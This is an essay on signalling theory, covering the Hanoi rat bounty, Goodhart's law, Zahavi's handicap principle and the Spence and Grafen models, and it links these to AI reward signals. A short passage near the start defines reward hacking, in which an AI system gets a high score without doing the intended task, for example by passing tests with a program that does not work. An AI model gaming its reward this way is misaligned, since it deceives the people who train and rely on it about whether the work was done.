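# Honest and costly signalling as a check on the exploitation of proxies, from animal displays to AI rewards

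## Proxies, signals and the problem of honesty

Signalling theory is the study of how one party learns about another from the other's displays, and of when those displays are worth believing. Biologists apply it to antlers, bright plumage and the begging of chicks, and economists apply it to degrees and job applications. In both fields, when the two parties want different things and an unimpressive individual could benefit from producing an impressive display, it is not obvious why the display should carry any information.

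A peahen cannot inspect a peacock's health or genes, so she judges him partly by his train. Employers cannot see ability directly, so they rely on grades. People who train AI systems face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a computer gives the system's outputs a numerical score, called the reward signal, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the goal the score stands for, as when a program passes its tests but doesn't do what it was meant to do.

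In each of these cases, the goal is what the judging party wants, such as a healthy mate, an able worker or a task properly done. The proxy is the observable quantity that the judging party rewards in place of the goal. The signaller produces a signal, and the receiver responds to it. A signal is honest if the receiver can infer the signaller's true quality or state from it, at least on average. Honesty in this sense does not depend on sincerity, so a peacock's train can be an honest signal even though he intends nothing by it. Because the definition is statistical, a signal that occasionally misleads can also be honest.

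### The Hanoi rat bounty and Goodhart's law

In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries climbed steeply, yet the population underground seemed no smaller. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying for tails alone and opened the scheme to the public at one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. Then people began to notice live rats without tails, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the programme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the city's rat population surged.

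The story opens a long article by John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which tries to bring failures of this kind in government, business, biology and AI under one description. They use four roles. A regulator pursues a goal by influencing others through some form of feedback; in Hanoi this was the colonial government. The goal is the state of affairs the regulator seeks, here fewer rats. An agent is whatever the feedback acts on, here the people bringing in rats. The proxy is the output of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal, here corpses and later tails. The roles map fairly directly onto the terms of signalling theory:

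| Case | Receiver (regulator) | Signaller (agent) | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | colonial government | people delivering rats | fewer rats | corpses, then tails |
| Mate choice | peahen | peacock | a healthy mate | the train |
| Hiring | employer | applicant | an able worker | grades, degrees |
| AI training | developer, acting through the training process | the AI system | a task properly done | the reward signal |

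None of these roles requires a mind. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, and in 1920 an observer watched 18 newborns of one opossum species compete for 13 teats. The race works as a test of vigour. John and colleagues suggest that natural selection has therefore favoured newborns with exceptionally strong forearms, so that a weak infant that put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that grew evenly. The infant does this without intending to cheat. "Goal" is also shorthand when the regulator is an animal. A peahen behaves as if she were trying to secure fit offspring, whether or not she has any such aim in mind.

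Officials in Hanoi could not directly reward a fall in the number of rats, because they could not keep a running count, and even with a perfect count they would not have known whom to pay. John and colleagues add that no regulator can foresee every consequence of what it rewards, and that choosing consistently between options means ranking them on a single scale, however much information goes into it. An AI system's reward signal is such a scale. Oliver Braganza, one of the article's four authors, says in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that the function that scores an AI's options is by definition a proxy for what people want from it, since complex human goals often seem impossible to capture fully in mathematics.

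The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar wording in 1997, in a critique of the spread of auditing in higher education.

Taken literally the law is too strong, because plenty of measures survive being targets. John and colleagues make a more careful claim. They expect pressure on a proxy, pushing it away from the goal, whenever two conditions hold:

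- Feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents. The regulator pays, promotes, mates with or otherwise selects them according to how much of the proxy they produce. Many writers add that higher stakes mean more pressure.
- There are ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal. A Hanoi resident could get a tail by killing a rat, by docking a live one, or by breeding a litter, and only the killing helped the city.

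The second condition matters because useless ways of raising a proxy often take little effort. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. John and colleagues suppose that more complicated systems are more likely to contain such a shortcut, though they concede that this idea still needs rigorous testing.

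Other forces can counteract this pressure. A company whose internal targets drift too far from what earns money may go bankrupt, and animals that respond to worthless displays should, other things equal, leave fewer descendants than animals that don't. In a reply to commentators, John and colleagues also distinguish two problems that people often confuse. Sometimes a proxy was poor from the start, for reasons unrelated to anyone pursuing it, and relying on it more heavily may even help. In other cases the proxy was decent until someone attached a reward to it, and relying on it more heavily makes things worse. Signalling theory is most useful in the second case, because it studies what stops signallers from producing a signal without the quality it is supposed to indicate.

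### Why honesty is a puzzle

Many signals between parties with opposed interests seem to be informative, though Goodhart's law suggests that most should be worthless. Honesty is easy to explain when interests coincide, since neither side gains from a misunderstanding. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* focuses on the harder case, in which honesty persists despite an incentive to lie.

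Begging chicks and their parents illustrate the conflict of interest between signaller and receiver. A parent does best by dividing food among its chicks according to need, but each chick would do best with somewhat more than that. The parent cannot observe need directly and has to rely on the begging. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) model this with a fitness curve for the signaller and another for the receiver, both plotted against the amount of the resource, here food, that is transferred. If nothing restrains the signaller, the curves peak at different amounts, and the gap between the peaks is the conflict of interest.

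The usual argument is that chicks that exaggerate would get more food, so exaggeration would spread. Loud begging would stop being informative, parents that ignored it would do better than parents that responded, and the signalling would break down. Since chicks still beg and parents still respond, something must be limiting exaggeration.

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) point out that a signal can persist without being honest even on average, and that deceptive signals are common in nature. Some edible butterflies, for example, have the wing patterns of toxic ones, and predators keep avoiding the pattern. The survival of a signal is therefore weak evidence that it is honest, and a theory of honesty should also explain when to expect deception.

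Game theorists make the question of honesty precise using equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, signallers of different types send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all send the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it. Asking whether a signal is honest is close to asking whether the separating outcome is stable.

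A small model shows what stability takes. In *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (2021), which builds on work by the economist Michael Spence, individuals are of high type (H) or low type (L) and may pay a cost K to send a signal that gets them matched with others who send it. Write V(H, L) for what a high type gets from a low-type partner, and so on. High types will signal if

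V(H, H) − K > V(H, L),

and low types will stay out if

V(L, H) − K < V(L, L).

Together these conditions require the cost K to be more than a low type would gain from a better partner and less than a high type would gain. Suppose a high-type partner is worth an extra 10 to a high type and an extra 4 to a low type. Any K between 4 and 10 then separates them. If K is below 4, the separation breaks down because low types have a reason to signal too, and if it is above 10, nobody signals and the types look alike.

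In this model, K is the same for both types, so low types don't signal because they have less to gain. High types incur the cost K however rare low types become. Even with one low type in a million, everybody else still incurs it to avoid being mistaken for that one.

### Three kinds of cost

Writers on signalling use "cost" for at least three quantities, and much of the disagreement in the field is about which of them keeps signals honest. For example, suppose a used-car dealer can offer a one-year guarantee. A good car needs $100 of repairs in its first year, a bad car needs $1,500, and buyers will pay $1,000 extra for a guaranteed car.

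The equilibrium cost is what honest signallers actually incur when neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Here it is the $100 that dealers in good cars spend on repairs.

Differential cost is the difference in what the same signal costs signallers of different quality. If a guarantee costs a seller $100 on a good car and $1,500 on a bad one, the differential cost is $1,400.

The cost of deception is what a signaller would lose by signalling a higher quality than it has. A dealer who guaranteed a bad car, for example, would collect $1,000 from the buyer but pay $1,500 for repairs, losing $500. In equilibrium no dealer guarantees a bad car, so this cost never appears in dealers' accounts.

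These quantities can vary independently. If good cars never broke down, the equilibrium cost would fall to zero and the guarantee would be just as convincing. If a $600 respray replaced the guarantee, and buyers at first paid the same $1,000 extra for it, honest dealers would spend six times as much as they did on repairs. But the respray would prove nothing, because it costs the same on any car, so a dealer with a bad car would also come out $400 ahead. The amount an honest dealer spends is therefore, by itself, very little guide to whether a signal is reliable. In their 2023 paper, Számadó and colleagues prove more generally that, in the class of models they study, the signalling cost at an honest equilibrium has no bearing on whether that equilibrium is stable.

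A differential cost isn't required either. The respray costs both dealers the same, and it fails as a signal because they also stand to gain the same $1,000. In the matching model the cost was also the same for everyone, but the signal still separated the types because they stood to gain different amounts. In both cases, deception has to cost more than it brings in for the signal to be honest.

The cost of deception can also come after the signal is sent. Any dealer can say "this car has never been in an accident" for free, but the prospect of a lawsuit restrains dishonest dealers. *How online misinformation works* (2025) distinguishes the costs of producing a false signal from the costs that follow from sending it, and adds that a penalty deters only if it is large enough to offset what the deceiver stands to gain. A rare lawsuit over a small sum would not be enough to deter a dishonest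 dealer.

### Five answers

John and colleagues include two ideas from signalling theory among the things that might keep a proxy from failing: costly signals, which fitter individuals can produce more easily, and index signals, which have a physical or causal link to the quality they show. They say they aim to review the proposed mechanisms without judging whether any of them holds in general, and they note that some researchers treat costly signalling as a scientific principle while others call it a mistake. That caution is reasonable in a survey, but it leaves open what someone designing a proxy should do. Unlike a peahen, who cannot redesign her preferences, an AI developer can redesign the reward signal at will, so it matters in practice which explanation of honesty is right.

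There are five main positions on the reliability of signals. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued from 1975 onwards that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, since only an individual with plenty to spare can waste so much. Spence, writing about job markets, and the biologist Alan Grafen, writing about mate choice, built models in which the same signal is more costly for less able signallers, so only the able find it worth sending. Defenders of index signals hold that some displays cannot readily be faked. The usual example is the roar of a red deer stag, whose resonances are supposed to reveal his size because they depend on the anatomy of his vocal tract. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's idea outright. Számadó and several co-authors have developed the view, including in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu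 and Takács, 2022), that deception has to be costly but honest signallers may bear no cost. Finally, sceptics doubt that reliability lasts, because signallers keep finding less costly ways to inflate a proxy and receivers keep raising the standard or adding new proxies, a cycle known as the proxy treadmill.

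## Zahavi's handicap principle: waste as proof of quality

Darwin explained the peacock's train by the preferences of peahens, but he never satisfactorily explained those preferences. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that ornaments start out as rough guides to health and then become exaggerated. Once most females prefer long trains, a female who mates with a long-trained male will have attractive sons, and that alone can keep the preference going, even if the train has become a poor guide to a male's other qualities.

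Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, thought that a female preference for a meaningless exaggeration could not last. Females judge males by voice, colour, movement and form together, so a female who kept following one such exaggeration would end up with a worse mate than a female who ignored it. He proposed instead that peahens benefit from preferring the train because it is bad for the peacock.

### The ornament as a test

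Zahavi's argument starts with a male whose tail is the best length for survival. If females favour longer tails, their choice exaggerates the tail beyond that length, so the ornament must reduce survival. Zahavi called such an ornament a handicap and treated it as a test. A male who survives despite his tail has passed the test, which is harder the longer the tail.

Suppose males come in ten equally common grades of quality, from 1 to 10, and a male survives only if his grade is higher than the size of his ornament. Surviving males with an ornament of size 2 then have grades from 3 to 10, with an average of 6.5. Those with an ornament of size 6 have grades from 7 to 10, with an average of 8.5. A female cannot tell two survivors apart if their ornaments match, but she gets a better mate on average by choosing a larger ornament. Her preference works without any genetic link between ornament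 and quality. Zahavi saw that as an advantage, because such a link could break and leave low-grade males with large ornaments, whereas his test kills those males.

Zahavi acknowledged that preferring handicapped males has a drawback for females. A female would do better with an equally good male who had no handicap, if she could recognise him. Since she can't, she accepts a handicapped mate, and sons who will have the same handicap, in return for assurance about his quality. The preference benefits her only while that assurance is worth more than the harm the handicap does.

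A female could also judge a male by watching him for a long time before choosing him. Zahavi used this to explain why drakes are so colourful in northern ducks, which have only a short season to pair and breed. He cited a finding that warblers whose sexes look alike take longer to pair than warblers with colourful males. On this view, a handicap replaces long observation when the female has too little time for it.

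Zahavi also expected the handicap to test something the female cares about, so the handicap should relate to the main ecological problems of the species. Zahavi (2011), in *Address by Professor Amotz Zahavi*, illustrated this with a rich man, who can advertise his wealth by waste in a way that a poor man cannot, and a brave person, who can take risks that a coward would not. In the 1975 paper, he said that his animal examples were a new way to look at known facts and did not prove the principle.

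### Signal selection

Amotz Zahavi and his wife Avishag, also a biologist, set out the fullest version of the theory in their 1997 book *The Handicap Principle*. The book emphasises waste. In a passage that Penn and Számadó quote, the Zahavis write: "The investment – the waste itself – is just what makes the advertisement reliable."

The handicap principle goes further than the claim that signals are costly. Digging a burrow takes energy too, but selection favours animals that dig the same burrow with less effort. If the Zahavis are right, an animal that found a less wasteful way to display would undermine the display, because weaker animals could then copy it.

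Zahavi therefore divided evolution into two processes. His *Some Comments on Sociobiology* (1981) named one "signal selection" and argued that it gives signals a cost which makes them reliable. The other, which the 1997 book calls "utilitarian selection", shapes all other traits for efficiency. He regarded Darwin's sexual selection as part of signal selection, but the fit is not exact. *Signal failure on central line* (1998), the zoologist Harry Miller's review of the book in Times Higher Education, explains that signal selection covers signals to any audience, including enemies and partners, while features that actually help an animal win fights belong under utilitarian selection. Zahavi added that a signal loses its value once every animal can produce it, like an inflated currency, whereas a useful trait persists however common it becomes.

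With the audience widened in this way, the principle could apply to almost anything. A gazelle that sees a wolf may leap high into the air before fleeing. The Zahavis interpreted the leaps as a handicap that shows the wolf that a chase would be a waste of time. They thought hungry babbler fledglings cry loudly so that predators will hear them, which forces the parents to feed them quickly. In the 2011 address, Zahavi said that a child who asks for the same familiar book every night is measuring how much time the parent will give up.

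Zahavi's most developed case was altruism among Arabian babblers, birds that he and his collaborators watched in the desert for 40 years. Babblers stand guard while others feed, share food when still hungry, and mob predators. They also compete to do these things, and dominant birds often interfere aggressively when subordinates try to help. Zahavi concluded that helping is a handicap that earns prestige. The interference is hard to explain if babblers help only for the sake of others. But it would also fit other theories in which the helper benefits, even if the benefit doesn't depend on waste.

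Miller complained that the book offered too little evidence for many of its examples and none for some. He also pointed out that the predator might reach the fledglings before their parents did.

Signal selection has a more basic problem. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and long survival is only one way to do that. A train that shortens a peacock's life but brings him many more offspring is therefore efficient, so ordinary natural selection can explain it. Penn and Számadó point out that if an extra cost makes a signal believable, the cost serves a purpose and shouldn't be called "waste". They also say that Zahavi never explained how signal selection works. Richard Dawkins had earlier made the related objection that if selection favoured handicaps as such, males should evolve to have one leg and one eye.

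Zahavi's theory also left little room for deception. In his 1981 commentary he wrote that when one animal seems to be cheating another, the most likely explanation is that the observer doesn't yet know the species well enough. Edible butterflies that mimic toxic ones are hard to reconcile with this view, although he allowed that some victims might be unable to evolve a defence.

### The son inherits the handicap

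The biologist John Maynard Smith, who helped to bring game theory into the study of evolution, had persuaded Zahavi to publish the idea. In Web of Stories' *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*, an interview recorded in 1997, he recalled wanting a written account that biologists could examine in detail. He said Zahavi rejected mathematical models on principle. When asked how cost related to handicap in Zahavi's sense, he indicated that he did not understand the relationship himself.

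In 1976 Maynard Smith, and separately Davis and O'Donald, modelled the argument mathematically. Their main worry was that if a female picks a handicapped male, her sons inherit his handicap along with his good genes. To see why this matters, consider a simplified case in which half of all males are born with good genes and half with poor ones, and compare what happens with no handicap and with two kinds of handicap.

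| | Survival with good genes | Survival with poor genes | Share of survivors with good genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 80% | 40% | 2 in 3 |
| Handicap that halves survival | 40% | 20% | 2 in 3 |
| Handicap that takes off 30 points | 50% | 10% | 5 in 6 |

A handicap that takes 30 percentage points off every male's chance of survival works as a test of quality, because it reduces survival proportionally more for males with poor genes. If the handicap instead halves every male's chance, it kills many males, but the survivors are no better on average than they would be without it.

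Even then, a female who chooses better genes may have fewer surviving young. In a simplified case where offspring take after their fathers and only males grow the ornament, about 73% of her daughters and about 43% of her sons survive if she mates with a male who carries the 30-point handicap, against 67% of both if she picks a male without it. Her surviving sons might make up the difference by attracting more mates, but that would be Fisher's explanation, which Zahavi was trying to replace.

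The published models gave similar results. According to Penn and Számadó, Davis and O'Donald found that any advantage to choosy females soon disappears, and Maynard Smith found that the idea failed even when daughters did not have the handicap.

Zahavi (1977) replied in *The Cost of Honesty* that his critics had modelled the wrong kind of handicap. Young or weak deer grow small antlers or none, so few animals carry more than they can bear. He also thought it reasonable to assume that the same handicap burdens a high-quality animal less. If animals match their ornaments to their condition, the total burden can be very small, and only the occasional mutant that grows too large an ornament suffers heavily.

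Zahavi also answered the worry that selection would use up the genetic differences that females were choosing between. Suppose that animals with two different copies of a gene, Aa, do best, and that aa animals cannot reproduce successfully. Matings between Aa animals keep producing aa offspring, so females always have aa males to avoid. A marker that kills aa animals but only slightly harms the rest would then reliably show, in every generation, that a male carrying it is not aa.

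In the 1980s, Maynard Smith separated three versions of the idea:

- A *fixed* handicap develops in every male that carries the gene for it, whatever his condition. The weak carriers tend to die, which is what makes the ornament informative. This is the version from 1975.
- A *conditional* handicap develops only in males of high quality.
- A *revealing* handicap develops in all males, but how well it develops depends on their condition, so a sick male might have dull plumage. Maynard Smith later moved these out of the handicap category and called them index signals.

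Zahavi's 1977 proposal doesn't quite fit any of these, since his males adjust the size of the ornament by degrees. Grafen's 1990 model, which convinced most biologists that Zahavi had been right, supported this version. It differs a good deal from the original 1975 theory, in which the ornament was reliable because it killed unfit males. In the 1977 version, the ornament was reliable because unfit males did not grow it. A theory in which honest animals give up very little is hard to reconcile with the claim that waste makes signals reliable.

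In *Sexual Selection* (1987), the biologist Andrew Pomiankowski showed that the fixed version can exaggerate both ornament and preference if the effects of the handicap and the genes for survival do not simply multiply. The "halving" row of the table shows why it fails when they do. A revealing handicap could also work. But in his models, the handicap principle alone could not start a female preference while the handicap was rare.

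### Widowbirds and peacocks

Malte Andersson's (1982) *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* reports the best-known field experiment. Male long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya have tails about half a metre long. Andersson divided 36 males into groups of four. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 14 cm and glued the removed feathers onto another's, lengthening it by about 25 cm. He cut and reglued the tail of a third male and left the fourth alone, to check that the handling made no difference. He then counted the new nests in each male's territory and found that the males with lengthened tails had the most.

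Számadó and colleagues take this and similar experiments as evidence against Zahavi, because a long tail attracts mates and is therefore a beneficial investment rather than a wasteful handicap. That is a good objection to the word "waste", but it's less clear that it refutes the theory, since Zahavi also expected females to prefer longer tails, and he said in 2011 that a handicap which fits an animal's quality increases its fitness. Fisher's theory predicts the same preference. Telling the two theories apart would require knowing whether the lengthened tails reduced survival, and by how much more in weak males than in strong ones, which nest counts don't measure. The experiment does show that females responded to the proxy itself, because Andersson had lengthened the tails without making the males any better.

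Measurements of the peacock's train, Zahavi's main example of a burden on movement, are harder to reconcile with his principle. Graham Askew (2014), in *The elaborate plumage in peacocks is not such a drag*, measured peacocks' take-off performance before and after removing their trains and found no significant difference. The train made up 6.9% of body weight and roughly doubled the drag on the body, but overcoming that drag took only about 0.1% of the power needed for flight. Thavarajah and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, found that peacocks with trains used less energy in walking and running than peacocks without them.

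Számadó and colleagues count both studies as failures of costly signalling on its own best-known examples. The results undermine the claim that the train tests a male's ability to move, but they leave open other burdens, such as growing the feathers each year or being easier for predators to see. They also measure the burden on a peacock of the train he actually grew. A defender of the 1977 version would expect that burden to be small, and would want to know how much the same train would burden a sickly male, which is much harder to measure.

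### Whether cost causes honesty

Biologists have found many signals that are both costly and honest. This is weaker support for Zahavi than it may seem, because the cost may not be what keeps the signals honest. Someone who watched only honest used-car dealers, for example, might think their small repair bills keep them honest, when the deterrent is the much larger bill that a dealer in bad cars would face.

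Survival records have a similar problem. Penn and Számadó note that males with larger ornaments often survive better than other males. Healthier males may simply grow bigger ornaments, so comparing large and small ornaments in the wild can't reveal what the ornament costs. An experimenter would have to change the cost of a signal and see whether its reliability changed too.

Testing for waste is even harder, because any call has to be loud enough to hear, and that takes energy even when the caller has no reason to lie. Zahavi's theory predicts an extra cost beyond this energy, which serves only to make the call believable. Penn and Számadó, who reject the handicap principle altogether, say nobody has proposed a way to measure this extra cost.

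Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple* (2023), reply that the critics have left casual readers with the wrong impression. They agree that the handicap *principle*, the claim that all costly honest signals work this way, is false. But they defend the handicap *hypothesis*, which says that a signal can be honest and still impose a substantial cost on honest signallers if it costs more for animals with less of the relevant quality. Whether honest signallers bear a substantial cost depends on how the cost rises with the strength of the signal. If it rises smoothly, every signaller bears some cost. If it stays near zero until the signal would become an exaggeration and then rises sharply, honest signallers bear almost none. They see these cases as two ends of one scale, and think only field biologists can find out where particular species fall on it.

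This defence is sound, but it gives up much of what Zahavi claimed. Chisausky and colleagues themselves say that his 1975 proposal differed substantially from the modern one. In their version, the difference in costs between signallers deters cheating, and the cost that honest animals bear is a by-product of how costs happen to rise.

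## Spence and Grafen: signals that cost the less able more

Economists had explained honesty by differences in cost before Zahavi wrote about peacocks. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer usually learns what a worker can do only some time after hiring them. Employers therefore judge applicants by their schooling, but applicants choose how much schooling to get in response to the wages employers offer for it. Spence asked when employers could still learn anything about applicants' ability from their schooling.

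### Schooling as a signal

In Spence's main example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker is worth 2. Schooling makes neither more productive. An amount y of schooling costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Employers pay workers what they expect them to be worth.

Suppose employers believe that everyone with at least y* of schooling is able and that everyone else is not. They offer 2 to applicants who reach y* and 1 to the rest. Schooling short of y* earns nothing, and schooling beyond it earns nothing extra, so each applicant gets either none or exactly y*. After subtracting the cost of schooling, they end up with:

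| | No schooling | Schooling of y* |
|---|---|---|
| Less able | 1 | 2 − y* |
| Able | 1 | 2 − y*/2 |

The less able do better without schooling if the requirement, y*, is above 1, and the able do better with schooling if y* is below 2, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If the requirement is 1.5, an able worker who meets it ends up with 1.25 and a less able worker who met it would end up with 0.5, while either would have 1 without schooling.

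Anyone who passes as able gets the same wage gain of 1, so only a difference in cost can separate the groups here. Spence therefore treated it as a critical assumption that signalling costs fall as ability rises.

Spence described the market as a loop. Employers set wages according to what they believe about schooling, applicants respond to the wages, and employers revise their beliefs once they see how productive their recruits are. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this loop leaves unchanged. If employers believe that a schooling level of 1.5 distinguishes able workers, each year's recruits will confirm that belief. An outsider would think schooling had made those workers productive.

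Any requirement between 1 and 2 works, so there are infinitely many equilibria of this kind, and some waste much more than others. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 increases what able workers spend from 0.55 to 0.95, but employers could already tell the groups apart perfectly at 1.1. Spence pointed out that men and women with identical abilities and schooling costs could get stuck with different requirements, say 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, because nothing in an employer's experience would contradict either one.

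Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are able and nobody signals, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less able get 1, and the able get 2 minus more than 0.5 for schooling, which also leaves them below 1.5. If only a fifth of workers are able, the average wage is 1.2, and an able worker who meets a schooling requirement of 1.1 ends up with 1.45. The able then gain, while the less able drop from 1.2 to 1. Spence accepted that sorting people into the right jobs has a value to society that the example omits, but noted that raising the requirement further still doesn't improve the sorting.

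A cost difference does not guarantee separation, either. Suppose employers pay 1 to anyone below y* and the average wage to anyone who reaches it. If half the workers are able and y* is below 0.5, everybody gets the schooling, because it raises their wage by 0.5, which is more than it costs them. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the job requirement persists although it carries no information about ability. Separation can also fail if schooling is available only in certain amounts. If the only options are 1 and 3, then 1 is too little to deter the less able and 3 is too much to be worthwhile for the able.

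### Grafen's model of advertising

Grafen's model has the same core as Spence's but allows a continuous range of quality. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen 1990), each male has a quality q, which females cannot see and he cannot change. He produces a display of size a, for "advertising", and females treat him as if his quality were p. A male strategy is a rule A(q) that gives a display for each quality, and a female strategy is a rule P(a) that gives an assessment for each display. A female loses fitness if she overestimates or underestimates a male's quality.

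Grafen looked for a pair of rules that forms an equilibrium. He showed that such a pair exists, and that it is honest, under three main conditions:

- A larger display lowers a male's fitness if females' assessment of him stays the same.
- A better assessment raises his fitness if his display stays the same.
- The cost of displaying slightly more, divided by the benefit of a slightly better assessment, is smaller for better males.

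The third condition plays the same role as Spence's costs of y and y/2. It holds, for example, if a small increase in the display costs good males less than poor males and a better assessment helps good males at least as much.

To show how this works, Grafen gave males the fitness

w = p^r × q^a,

with q between 0 and 1. The factor q^a is the male's chance of surviving. At a display of 1, a male of quality 0.4 survives with probability 0.4, and doubling the display cuts this to 0.16. For a male of quality 0.8, the same doubling cuts survival only from 0.8 to 0.64. The factor p^r stands for the number of mates he gets if he survives. The constant r measures how strongly mating success depends on the females' assessment, and a given r is roughly what would result if each female chose the best of r + 1 males.

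To find the stable rules, take logarithms, so that the male's problem is to choose the a that maximises

r ln P(a) + a ln q.

If he increases a slightly, this changes at the rate

r P′(a)/P(a) + ln q.

The first term is what he gains from a better assessment. The second is what he loses in survival, and it is negative because q is less than 1. At his best display the two cancel out. Now impose honesty, p = q, so that females assess him correctly at that display. Replacing q with P(a) gives

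r P′(a)/P(a) = −ln P(a).

If L stands for −ln P(a), a positive number that shrinks as the assessment improves, the equation becomes L′ = −L/r. This is exponential decay, in which L falls by the same proportion for every unit of display.

The starting point comes from the worst male, of quality q0. Females already treat him as the worst, so he would waste anything he spent on display, and he shows the minimum, a0. Therefore L = −ln q0 when a = a0, and solving for a gives

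A(q) = a0 − r ln(ln q / ln q0).

The rate of change above also shows that honesty is each male's best choice and not his worst. Substituting the females' rule into it gives ln q − ln P(a), which is positive while females underrate him and negative once they overrate him. His fitness therefore rises up to the honest display and falls beyond it.

### Why faking fails in the model

Let r = 3, q0 = 0.2 and a0 = 0. Grafen started the scale of a at 1. Starting at 0 means that a male who doesn't display is certain to survive, and it doesn't change how far above the minimum each male's best display is. The next table compares two males who can each produce any of four displays.

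| Females assess him as | Display this takes | Fitness if his quality is 0.2 | Fitness if his quality is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.0066 | 0.0122 |
| 0.4 | 1.69 | 0.0042 | 0.0136 |
| 0.6 | 3.44 | 0.0008 | 0.0092 |

Each male does best with the display that matches his own quality. A male of quality 0.2 has a fitness of 0.0080 if his display is honest and about 0.0042 if he copies the display of a male with twice his quality.

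Copying the better male's display doesn't benefit the weaker male, even though females believe it. Any male judged to have a quality of 0.4 instead of 0.2 gets eight times as many mates, because the number of mates rises with the cube of perceived quality. A display of 1.69 cuts the better male's survival by a factor of about 4.7, so the eightfold gain is worth it for him. The same display cuts the weaker male's survival by a factor of about 15, so he loses more than he gains. The eightfold gain lies between the two losses, just as Spence's wage premium lies between the two groups' costs of education.

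Small exaggerations barely reduce a male's fitness. A male of quality 0.2 who displayed like one of quality 0.25 would lose only about 5% of his fitness. Displays in the model are exactly honest because females perceive them without error and males choose them without error. If there were some error in either, we would expect minor exaggeration to be common, since selection would do little to remove it.

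### How much honest males have to advertise

In Grafen's example, a male's honest display depends on how choosy females are as well as on his own quality. If r rises from 3 to 4, making females choosier, the display of a male of quality 0.4 rises from 1.69 to 2.25.

The quality of the worst male matters too, which Grafen found more unexpected. If the worst male had a quality of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the male of quality 0.4 would have to display at 2.76, and if the worst had a quality of 0.01, he would have to display at 4.84. Each male has to display enough to stop the males just below him from copying him, and they have to do the same, so the displays build up from the bottom. This effect depends only on the range of quality, not on how common the poor males are. Grafen suggested that biologists comparing ornaments across species should consider how bad the worst males are.

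In this example, survival first falls and then rises with quality. On Grafen's original scale, with the same r and q0, males of quality 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have about a 20%, 9%, 10% and 21% chance of surviving. Males with larger displays can therefore survive less often or more often than males with smaller ones, though displaying lowers every male's chance of survival. Overall fitness, which includes mating, always rises with quality.

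Grafen also addressed Maynard Smith's worry that a female who chooses a handicapped male gets handicapped sons. In a second version of the model, females want a male whose chance of surviving is high even after his display has reduced it, so the harm from the display falls on them too. Honest signalling is still stable, but the displays are smaller. On the scale that starts at 1, the 0.4 male displays at about 1.53 rather than 2.69.

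The model also allows some cheating. Suppose displaying is less of a burden for a minority of males than for others of the same quality. They will display more than their quality warrants, and females, who can't tell them apart from better males, will trust large displays a little less. Grafen described such cheats as imposing "a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal". Too many cheats would make the signalling break down. The model therefore predicts honesty on average, and it requires displaying to be less of a burden for better males in most cases, but not all.

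*A Note on Errors in Grafen's Strategic Handicap Models* (Siller 1998) identified a gap in Grafen's proof by showing that if the cost of extra display becomes small enough, the best display for some males is infinitely large. This makes no sense for a tail, because very long tails are always costly. But if the signal is the proportion of the body that is black, and black pigment costs little, the best males would all turn completely black. Females could no longer tell them apart, which would give a second signal a chance to spread. Grafen accepted the correction in a published reply.

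Grafen drew a stronger conclusion from a proof of the converse. If males benefit from more favourable assessments, and a stable pair of rules exists in which better males display more, then the signal must be honest and costly, and it must satisfy the third condition at least near the equilibrium. He took this to vindicate Zahavi's claim that honesty requires waste, an interpretation that Penn and Számadó reject. The model can be applied to roaring stags, begging chicks and leaping antelope, but Grafen stressed that this only makes such explanations coherent, and that evidence is needed to tell whether they are correct.

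### Begging, where need changes the benefit

When Grafen applied his model to nestlings, he assumed that parents want to feed the chicks that are growing best, and that begging costs a weak chick more. Begging would then signal quality. In a 1991 model, the biologist Charles Godfray treated it as a signal of need. *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* suggests that a signal of quality makes more sense when parents are unlikely to raise the whole brood, since they may do best by investing in the most valuable chicks.

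*Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains that in Godfray's model, begging harder costs every chick the same extra amount, whatever its condition, but a hungry chick gains more from an extra mouthful than a well-fed one. Chisausky and colleagues give the example of calls that take little energy but attract predators. The danger is the same for every chick, so a well-fed chick that begged loudly would risk more than the extra food is worth to it. At the honest equilibrium, chicks beg at a different intensity for each level of need, so parents can infer a chick's need from its begging.

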